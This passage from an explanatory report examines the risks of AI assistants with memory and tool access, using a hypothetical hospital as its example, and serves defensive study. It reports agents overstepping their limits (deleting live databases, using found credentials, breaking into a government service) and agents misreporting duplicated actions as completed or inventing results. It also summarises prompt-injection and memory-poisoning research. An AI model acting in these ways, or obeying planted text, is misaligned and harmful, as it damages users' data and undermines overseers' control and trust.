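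A rate of 0.3 therefore means 12 of the 40 probes. Violations included leaking private information and making commitments without authority.

The study compared eight memory designs on a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, and on Enron mailboxes. The table covers five of the designs.

| Memory design | What it keeps | How it retrieves | Violation rate in the simulated offices |
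| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term memory | A fixed number of recent items, word for word | Newest items only | Roughly flat, often 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Long-term memory | Everything, word for word | By similarity, ignoring age | Rose with exposure |
| Generative Agents | Observations, plus reflections on them | By similarity, age and importance | Rose with exposure |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Every item, plus a summary of each | By similarity, with a model filtering the results | Rose with exposure |
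| MemTree | A tree whose upper levels summarise the lower ones | By similarity, mostly ignoring age | Rose with exposure |

In the four designs whose rates rose, the rates reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5. On the Enron mailboxes the rates were only about 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the ranking of designs were similar. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. MemTree was a partial exception, since its rate was much lower after a full shuffle.

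Al-Tawaha and colleagues associate the rise with two design choices, broad search and heavy summarising. The evidence is better for broad search than for summarising. Long-term memory, one of the designs with the largest rises, doesn't summarise at all. Generative Agents, which the researchers cite as an example of the harm from summaries, scores only 0.15 out of 1 on their measure of how much summarised material a design returns.

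The researchers used one random set of harmless requests and one hard set, drawn from requests that had caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot. The hard set makes the effect easier to see, but the random set showed the same rise at lower rates. None of these rates is an estimate of how often violations would occur in a real office.

The judge also reported too many violations. A human checked 855 pairs of replies and agreed with 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had reported. The judge had missed none, so the published rates are upper bounds. For the registrar, the human confirmed only 29% of the reported violations.

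Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not depend on how much the system remembers, so they can't create a false trend. This is plausible but not certain, because the judge wrongly flagged 112 replies with memory and only 35 without.

A second experiment avoids the problem by using a text search instead of a judge to detect leaks. The researchers gave coding agents 20 routine tasks, put unique strings in the files that held passwords and other credentials, and used software to search the agents' output for those strings. In each task, the agent's memory held a note it had written earlier about how to do the job, and following the note carelessly would expose a credential. The researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated material around the note, up to 20,000 tokens.

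Exposure rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. No agent flagged the problem. The percentages are rough because they come from 20 tasks, but the consistent direction makes it less likely that the judge caused the trend in the office tests.

### Leaks, stale facts and overconfident summaries

**Leakage between contexts.** In the Enron data, an outside creditors' committee asked about the status of a portfolio, and the assistant replied that there were 85,088 active deals, a figure from a note meant for internal reconciliation. In the registrar's office, the assistant told a student called Michael Johnson that he had conditional approval to graduate, in words that closely followed a stored message to Michelle Johnston. A similarity search tends to bring together similar names and similar requests.

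One user's working conventions can also affect another user's answers. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital databases and saves its solutions for reuse. One user might explain that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent could then apply that meaning for a colleague who wanted the calendar year. On two databases of intensive-care patients, such conventions changed the results in 60% and 71% of runs. The researchers deliberately paired each convention with questions it could spoil, so these are also stress-test figures. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no error message.

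Memory can lead an assistant to use stale facts. When answering one Enron email thread, the assistant used an old postcode from memory even though the thread included a correction.

Search by similarity can rank outdated memories highly, just as it can outdated guidelines. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this kind of search on 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

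Some changes are harder to detect because they make a memory about something else out of date. For example, a patient who starts dialysis may need new doses of several medicines, even though the notes about those medicines haven't changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 everyday scenarios involving outdated memories and found that models struggle with these indirect effects. The models also often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions.

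A memory system's summaries can add claims that their sources don't contain. Two emails stated that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system summarised them as severance of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Neither email supported that figure or mentioned a policy covering other staff, but a reviewer who saw only the summary could not have known this.

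### How long a wrong memory lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one false statement in the model's third reply in 15-turn conversations and tracked it for the remaining 12 turns. The error could reach later replies because the system had saved it, or because the user's next question assumed it was true. They ran each conversation with both routes open, with each one alone, and with neither.

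The experiment used two small models of about 7 billion parameters. With one of them, Qwen2.5, the error raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 points after 12 turns. The error lasted longer in the stored memory, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had stopped appearing in ordinary replies. Someone reading the conversation could easily have thought the problem was gone.

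How long the error lasted also depended on how the system stored its memory. The error gradually faded when the system rewrote its memory after every turn, but it stayed when the system kept each exchange as a separate record. Rewriting is not a safe fix, though, because it can also lose true facts.

Xiao and colleagues then compared repairs, using Qwen2.5 and the design that rewrites its memory. They applied each repair just before the third turn after the error and measured how often the model still repeated the error when asked direct questions. The baseline was a conversation that had never contained the error.

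| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.178 | None |
| The conversation only | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The stored memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring the conversation meant replacing the false history with a clean one. Typing "that's wrong" does less, because the false reply stays in the history and the system may not save the correction. An apology from the assistant is therefore not evidence that it has corrected the stored record.

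The researchers also knew which statement was false, but in practice someone has to find it. Jiang and colleagues examined this by planting wrong values in stored records. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. Across 133 distorted records, the system answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% for the controls. The model quoted the distorted record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers, so a person who checked the citation would have found that the record supported the answer.

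Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record or image contained the fact, but by only 10 points when one did. When the model was not told that its answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions.

### One stale allergy note

Suppose the hospital's discharge assistant begins saving notes between tasks. These events are invented, like the other figures for the assistant.

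| Date | Hospital record | Assistant's memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | No known drug allergies | Saves "No drug allergies, confirmed with patient" |
| 10 June | A doctor adds a severe penicillin allergy | Still holds the March note |
| 22 September | Lists the penicillin allergy | Returns the March note for a new discharge |

On 22 September the patient is going home after a chest infection, and the model's context contains both statements. The model may well follow the record. But the note mentions a conversation with the patient, which could make the note look like the better evidence, and the model might draft an order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

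The note was true when the assistant wrote it, so it would have passed a check in March. The model and the drug guideline could also be unchanged since then.

The simplest protection is not to keep a second copy of a patient's allergies in the assistant's memory. The hospital record is the authoritative source for allergies, and the assistant already reads it for every order. Memory could be limited to facts that aren't recorded elsewhere, such as a patient's need for instructions in large print.

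### Separate stores, dates and source links

Some facts will still end up in memory, so the hospital needs to control who can retrieve them. A separate store for each patient would prevent one patient's note from appearing in another's order. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which three methods each blocked leaks between people: dividing the store, filtering by owner, and checking the owner of every item the search returned.

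The barriers between users' memories can fail because of ordinary software bugs. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system that extracted facts from one user's notes but left the owner field blank, so the software treated them as shared memory. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a filtered search still returned the protected item for about 44% of probes from another group. A hospital should therefore test for leaks by planting recognisable facts in one patient's store and trying to retrieve them from another's.

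Keeping each person's information separate would not have stopped the system from using the stale allergy note, which belonged to the right patient. It also can't stop a system from reusing a person's information in the wrong setting. The registrar's assistant once took course details from a request a student had made during a family emergency and put them in a reply about enrolment verification.

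Dates help with stale facts, but how a system uses them matters. Murshed first sorted the closest matches by date, which raised the share of searches with the current fact on top from 46% to 93%. The old version usually stayed in the context, though, and one of the two models tested then answered correctly only 33% of the time, down from 56%. Showing the models the year of each fact, which is easy in any system with reliable dates, raised accuracy to between 94% and 96%, whether or not the search had sorted by date.

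Overwriting the old version worked slightly better, but only when the software could match notes about the same fact. With exact name matching, the share of searches that put the current fact first fell from 97% to 17% when later notes used shortened names. Murshed also warns against overwriting where the history is part of the record, as in medicine. The system can instead keep an old fact and mark it as superseded, but this works only if the search uses the mark. Graphiti, a memory product, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts correctly, but its default search did not use the marks.

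An expiry date is a guess about when a fact will change. A six-month limit on the allergy note would have run out on 3 September, in time to prevent the error, but the note would have stayed in use for almost three months after the allergy appeared. A link to the source record is better here because, before the note is used, ordinary software could check whether the allergy entry had changed since 3 March and discard the note if it had.

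Links also make repair possible. When MemDoctor attributes an error to the writing stage, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. Across 1,711 ordinary questions, its repairs of all kinds corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so they did not measure whether bad repairs would build up over months. A hospital would do better to have a person approve any changes the system proposes to clinical facts.

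Cleaning memories before saving them is less dependable. Yang and colleagues had a model remove personal conventions from each record. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in a shared workplace chat, but only from 60% to 41% on one of the hospital databases. The conventions remained in the code that the agent had saved with its answers.

### Checking memories before the model reads them

A memory-induced violation requires a harmful item in the context, so software can check for one before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and topics in a request with those in each retrieved item, and also uses the item's age and similarity score. Its recall was 97.0% in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office.

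Its false alarms are a serious weakness. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision follows from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

The F1 scores of 0.692 for the medical practice and 0.573 for the registrar correspond to precision of about 0.54 and 0.40. These precision figures are approximate because the F1 scores are averages over eight memory designs. Roughly half the alarms were false, and the labels for true violations came from the same judge that had been found to report too many violations.

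A much larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false where violations are rare. If 20% of the medical test cases were violations, which is within the range of the reported rates, the monitor must have flagged about 21% of the safe cases. At that rate, if 2 of the hospital's 200 daily discharges involved a dangerous memory, the monitor would usually catch both but also raise about 41 false alarms a day.

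The consequences of a false alarm depend on the response to it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest removing the suspect items, answering without memory, or sending the case for verification. Removal is risky if the item is a correct allergy warning that nobody has entered in the hospital record. Sending every alarm to a pharmacist would be safer but would add more than 40 reviews a day. The hospital could first have ordinary software compare the flagged note with the current record, and call a pharmacist only if the two conflict or the record has no entry.

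The monitor would probably miss some of the errors that Jiang and colleagues planted. If a record has the right patient and medicine but the wrong dose, the monitor has no mismatch to detect. Only comparing the record with its source would expose that error.

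## What changes when the system can act through other software?

When a system can act through other software, its errors have effects outside the conversation, and correcting the text afterwards does not reverse them. A wrong dose in a draft does no harm unless someone uses the draft, but once the assistant has submitted the order, the pharmacy may fill it before anyone corrects the dose.

When an action seems to fail, the system may also not know whether it took effect. The system can repeat a failed search with little harm. But if it sends an order and gets no clear response, the order may or may not exist, and sending it again could be as harmful as giving up. The strongest models of 2026 handle the easier versions of this problem well, but the harder versions require changes to the software that receives the order.

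### Where a tool call can go wrong

For each tool call, the model chooses a tool and writes its arguments, which are the input values. The harness then runs the call and returns the result to the model. Any of these steps can go wrong.

| Failure | Example in the hospital | Why it is hard to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tool | The assistant replaces an existing order when it should have added one | Both calls are valid, and both succeed |
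| Wrong argument | The order has the right medicine but another patient's weight-based dose | The dose is within the normal range |
| Result that looks valid but isn't | The allergy service is down and returns an empty list | A patient with no allergies has an empty list too |
| Timeout after the action | The ordering system places the order, but its confirmation never arrives | An order that never arrived produces the same silence |
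| Action outside the task | While preparing a discharge, the assistant cancels a clinic appointment that seems to clash | The assistant has permission to change appointments |

Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. The allergy service could return "unavailable" instead of an empty list when a lookup fails, and the harness could refuse any tool call that is never needed to discharge a patient. A wrong but plausible dose is harder to catch because it passes a format check.

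### The order that was placed twice

Suppose a patient is going home with apixaban, a blood thinner. The first request reaches the ordering system, but the confirmation gets lost.

| Time | What happens | What the assistant's context shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:00 | The assistant orders "apixaban 2.5 mg, twice daily, 30 days" | One request |
| 14:02:10 | The ordering system records the order, and the network loses the confirmation | No change |
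| 14:02:30 | The harness stops waiting | "Request timed out" |
| 14:02:40 | The assistant orders "apixaban 2.5 mg, one tablet every 12 hours, 60 tablets" | A second request |
| 14:02:41 | The ordering system accepts it | "Order accepted" |

The two orders describe the same treatment, since two tablets a day for 30 days is 60 tablets. A conventional program would have resent identical text, and a simple duplicate check would have caught it. A language model writes the request again, possibly in different words, so a check that compares the text finds two different orders. The patient could go home with two boxes, labelled differently, and take both. The assistant would probably report a single order, because its context shows one failure and one success.

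The obvious remedy is to check for the first order before sending another. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and gave agents routine jobs such as charging customers for an invoice. The simulation inserted a fault at a chosen request. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the grading did not depend on a model's judgement. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

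| What really happened | What the agent saw | Runs in which the six strongest models duplicated the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action took effect and the confirmation was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect but the server reported an error | A server error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

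After a lost confirmation, the strong models nearly always checked before acting again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. Li inserted these faults, so the rates don't show how often real services lose a confirmation.

Checking fails when the request is still in progress, because there is nothing to find yet. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can solve this. Suppose a request times out, and the agent can't tell whether it has died or will take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the job when the request has died must send it again within some time T. Let λ be the time that records take to show a new action. If

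δ > T + λ

then every check the agent makes before resending gives the same answer in both cases. It will therefore also resend when the request is merely slow, and the action happens twice.

An agent can solve the problem by waiting if the service guarantees that every request finishes within a known time. It waits that long, plus the time the records take to update, and then checks once. When all slow requests took 90 seconds, a policy that allowed them 120 seconds worked in 99% of runs. When the delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, allowing an hour worked in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. According to Li, few services publish such a limit, and a patient who is ready to leave won't want to wait an hour.

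A lookup that misses recent actions can be worse than none. When the strong models had no way to look up an action, they duplicated it in 13% of runs with faults, compared with 28% when they could check up-to-date records and 31% when the records lagged. Models without a lookup usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, while those with one relied on its results. So if the hospital lets its assistant search recent orders, the search should include requests still in progress.

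The hospital also cannot rely on the assistant to report the duplicates it creates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the job as completed.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label for one intended action. The receiving system carries out the action at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original result. If a request is slow, the assistant can therefore resend the order safely, provided that it uses the same key. The payment company Stripe supports idempotency keys.

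In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed protection accepted a key. When Li made all eleven accept keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With slow requests, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first request without a key. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both repeats caused duplicates.

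The description of an unnecessary key can affect whether a model reuses a valid one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models both kinds of key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unnecessary one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

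It is safer for the harness to manage the keys, but the way it builds them matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this method:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change in the data will almost certainly change the code. If the payload, which is the content of the request, said "twice daily" the first time and "every 12 hours" the second, the two requests would have different keys and the ordering system would accept both apixaban orders. An identically worded repeat would also get a new key if it fell into the next time bucket. This method suits a program that promptly resends the same text, but not a model that rewords it.

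The hospital could build the key from the job instead, for example "discharge 4471, medicine 3". The harness would save the first request and, after a timeout, resend it unchanged without asking the model to write it again. This matters because some services, including Stripe, reject a repeated key if the request has changed. If a doctor changes the dose, that is a new action and needs a new key, so the assistant should have a separate tool for amending orders.

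The hospital should also check for automatic retries in the software around the model. Many programs resend failed requests without notifying the model. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of faulty runs without these retries and in 50% with them.

### Why an outside action is hard to undo

A dry run is a request to check an action and list its effects without carrying it out. In a dry run of the apixaban order, the ordering system could report that the patient already has an active order for the same medicine. Dry runs add a call to every action and depend on how thoroughly the receiving software checks. They also miss a slow earlier request that the system hasn't recorded yet.

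Designers can make some actions reversible. The hospital could hold each order for ten minutes before the pharmacy sees it, or hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. Holding orders would make every patient wait ten more minutes, including the great majority whose orders were right.

Compensation means taking a second action to offset the first, such as cancelling an order or refunding a payment. It doesn't always restore the original situation. Li counted a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had still been charged twice. Compensation can also go wrong. For example, an assistant that finds two apixaban orders might cancel both, or cancel one after the pharmacy has handed over both boxes.

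Some harnesses save the agent's context and files at intervals so that they can restore an earlier point after a mistake. Restoring the agent does not undo an order the pharmacy has already received. If the restored context comes from before the order, the assistant will place the order again. Li describes a system called AgentRewind that avoids this by treating outside calls as irreversible and replaying them from a log. The log must be stored separately from the state being restored so that it survives.

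### How the delivery of an error changes the next action

Many tool errors have a clear correct response. The system should retry after a temporary network fault, correct the request when a value is missing, and stop and tell the user when access is denied. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that a model's choice among these responses depends partly on where the error appears in the conversation. Their two main experiments used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

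The first experiment used 60 scenarios with tools that only read data. The researchers combined each scenario with three kinds of error and four ways of presenting the error, which made 720 conversations per model. They either left the error in the tool's result, where agents normally find it, or removed the failed call and described the failure in a note attached to the user's request. They tested each version with and without a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed.

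When the error appeared in its usual place without guidance, five of the first six models retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried. Moving the error into a note led those five to respond correctly almost every time. But the change had a dangerous side effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note did not stop it in any of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 when the failed call was kept in the conversation and the note followed in a new user message.

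The second experiment tested this arrangement on new scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent errors with the usual presentation, 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added the note, and 100% when they kept the call and put the note in a new message. The rise from 2% to 100% accounts for nearly all of the average gain from keeping the call instead of removing it. Without the two Llama models most affected, keeping and removing the call scored almost the same.

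The researchers also used 30 points from six real coding sessions. They tested one model in each size group, and the new message raised correct responses by 34 percentage points over the usual presentation, to between 56% and 58%. Because there were only six sessions, this is weak evidence about other work.

Woo and colleagues then built the new message into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognise errors by itself. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, a public test of tool failures, success rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another test, Loud/Quiet, the change made no measurable difference. The gain was probably limited in part because the engine gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. Models did better when the program calling the tools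 supplied the exact type of error.

The result most relevant to hospitals comes from a small test in which a service refused to give a coding agent data it needed. With the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs.

This approach could be dangerous for medication orders. The guidance for temporary faults is that a retry should succeed, but an order may have gone through despite a timeout, and a retry could then duplicate it. Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects such as duplicated actions, and they recommend limiting the retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

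### Three incidents

Two of the best-known incidents involved products that customers were using. The third involved an experimental model inside an AI company.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then output a message that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent could still delete the database because Lemkin's instruction was only text in its context and did not remove its permission to do so.

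In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account, as summarised by the news site Botcrawl, the agent had trouble with the login details for a test system. It searched files unrelated to its task, found an access key for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete the wrong storage volume.

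Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the live database and its attached backups. The disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway both later said that the data had been restored (Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the agent listing the safety rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. How a stray key gave the agent access to the backups explains more about the incident.

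In June 2026, "during internal training and evaluation", OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble locating them, it found a way into a Medicare statistics service run by the government agency Services Australia.

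According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. This account differs from OpenAI's first email to the agency, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials.

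The government learned of the breach very late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
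| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The agency repaired and strengthened its system, and OpenAI added network restrictions and more monitoring for its research models.

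This breach is weak evidence of how often public products do such things. But it matters to anyone who runs a public service, because Services Australia had not deployed the agent and could not test it beforehand.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Under this rule, the hospital assistant could read the record of the patient being discharged and create orders for that patient, but do nothing else, and its access would end when the discharge was complete. In the PocketOS case, the agent could not have deleted live storage if the key it found had lacked that permission. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that the agent could act on live infrastructure during work that was meant to be routine. Least privilege therefore has to cover any credentials the agent can find, as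 well as the ones it is given.

Restricting an assistant's permissions also limits its usefulness. If it can open only a newborn's record, it can't see a warning in the mother's. Somebody also has to define the permissions for each task, and legitimate work outside them has to wait for a person. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off after the Medicare breach when it introduced controls to block live internet access. The task had been part of training models to find public information, which is harder to practise without the live internet.

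Limits on spending and on the number of actions keep an error from growing. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. If the hospital's 200 discharges are spread over eight hours and each patient needs one order, the assistant submits about 25 orders an hour. A limit of 40 an hour would allow for busy periods and stop a loop that was placing hundreds. It would still let through up to 40 wrong orders an hour, and it would delay correct ones on an unusually busy afternoon. A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted with a single request.

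For that kind of action, approval by a person beforehand is the better protection. If a pharmacist spent two minutes on each of the 200 orders, the hospital would need 6 hours and 40 minutes of pharmacist time a day, which could use up most of the time the assistant saves. If only high-risk medicines on a list needed approval, and they made up a fifth of orders, the work would take 80 minutes. Approval helps only if the pharmacist keeps reading the orders, and the list also has to cover indirect effects. A request to delete a storage volume might not look irreversible to someone who believes the backups are elsewhere.

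Ordinary software should decide which actions need approval, because agents don't reliably take more care when the stakes are higher. After an unclear failure, the agents in Li's study repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of extra caution with irreversible actions.

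A safeguard can also make an agent less careful. Li tested a harness described as checking for an existing action before allowing a repeat. With this harness and slow requests, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The harness could not detect requests in progress either. A hospital should therefore test its assistant with every safeguard on, and include requests that take effect long after the assistant has stopped waiting.

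## What if someone plants false or hostile text in the context?

Planted text can change what a model writes and does, and training does not yet fully prevent this. In a November 2026 test, an automated attacker got Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make a tool call unrelated to its task in about a third of scenarios, given 320 attempts at each. A hospital therefore has to plan for attacks that succeed, mainly by limiting what its assistant can see and do.

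### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness joins the hospital's instructions, the pharmacist's question and an outside doctor's letter into one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each piece begins, but the labels are tokens too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. A model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, and it can lose track of which source a statement came from. A well-written database program avoids the first problem by sending commands and values separately, but an ordinary language model has no such separation.

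Prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It differs from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model break its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never use the system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "indirect prompt injection" to mean hostile instructions in outside content, such as an email or a tool result, that the application itself puts into the prompt.

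The hospital could tell the model to ignore commands in documents. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) argues that this instruction makes an attack harder but does not remove the weakness, because the planted text and the model's reasoning still share one channel.

Some attacks contain no instructions to the model. A forged guideline might give the wrong dose, and the model could repeat it as it would the dose in any other guideline. Dash and colleagues call these weak-signal attacks because nothing in the text looks out of place.

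### What attackers want and how the text gets in

An attacker may plant text in retrieved documents, memory or tool results to make the system state something false, disclose something private or take an unwanted action.

| Entry point | False statement | Disclosure | Unwanted action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved document | A forged guideline gives the wrong dose | A letter leads the assistant to put another patient's details in its reply | A letter leads it to order a medicine nobody prescribed |
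| Memory | A false note records that a patient tolerates penicillin | A stored note leads it to send out private details weeks later | A stored "preference" leads it to skip an approval step |
| Tool result | A compromised laboratory service returns an invented result | A service's reply leads it to send more of the record than the service needs | A service's reply leads it to cancel an appointment |

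Tool results can carry hostile text, a danger that is easy to overlook because the hospital chose the tools. A web search returns pages written by strangers, and guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The guidance also describes the "confused deputy", a trusted agent manipulated into acting for someone who lacks permission. The logs then record those actions under the agent's own valid identity, which can delay detection.

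Outsiders' text usually enters memory indirectly, when the system reads it in a document or tool result and then saves it. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a single email plants text that stays dormant until the user discusses a subject such as health or money. The text then causes the agent to send out private information.

### Why planted memories outlast the session

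Without memory, a hostile letter affects only the tasks in which the model reads it. An assistant with memory may save a summary of the letter, and a later search may return that summary after the letter has left the context. The summary is in the assistant's own words and may not show where it came from. Searches can also repeatedly return a planted document from the guideline index, but staff at least have a document to find and delete.

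Dash and colleagues measured this persistence with 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the planted message or a paraphrase of it was in memory. They then opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the planted message affected the response.

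| Agent | Message reached memory | Later session affected, if it had | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

The first two columns of figures are the paper's averages across the kinds of attack. The last column comes from multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and then averaging the products.

Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. So features that help an agent remember useful information also make it easier to poison. The exact rates could be quite different in other settings, since both agents used the same model and the researchers chose follow-up questions to match the planted message. In some tests, the researchers placed the hostile text directly in the context, labeled as outside data,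 instead of having the agent fetch it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, followed agents for longer. It added hostile text to one tool result, then gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna a series of ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. Tailoring the text to each memory system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

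Testing only the first session can badly understate the danger. With the tailored text and the memory system Graphiti, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 4% of runs during the session in which the text arrived, but in 30% during a later session.

Planted text also spread within memory. In the later tasks where the untailored text resurfaced, the memory system returned at least one later copy or rewritten record 18% to 40% of the time, depending on the system. Deleting the original note would have left those records in place. Source links on every note would help a hospital find them too.

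A large store of harmless memories gave some protection, because the planted text had to compete with more entries in each search. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations, all five systems returned the planted text less often. The attack had no later effect on one system, Letta, but with another, Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. These results don't contradict the office simulations, where a growing memory caused more unsafe answers because the accumulated material was itself the source of the harm.

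### How often injection succeeds in 2026

The best current measurement comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It used 100 scenarios in which a model used tools for a user and received hostile text in the last tool result. The attacker, which also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, could revise its text after each failure.

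| Model under attack | Scenarios lost within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |

An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the intended arguments. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product might resist attacks better. They also chose goals that were not necessarily harmful, so that a model could not score well just by recognising an action as dangerous. This makes the test relevant to hospitals, where an order for a normal dose of the wrong medicine looks routine.

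An attack's success depends heavily on the strength of the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition between human testers succeeded against recent Gemini models. A low success rate for a fixed collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against a capable attacker who adapts.

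A rate for one attempt doesn't reveal the rate for many. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in 2026, show why. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

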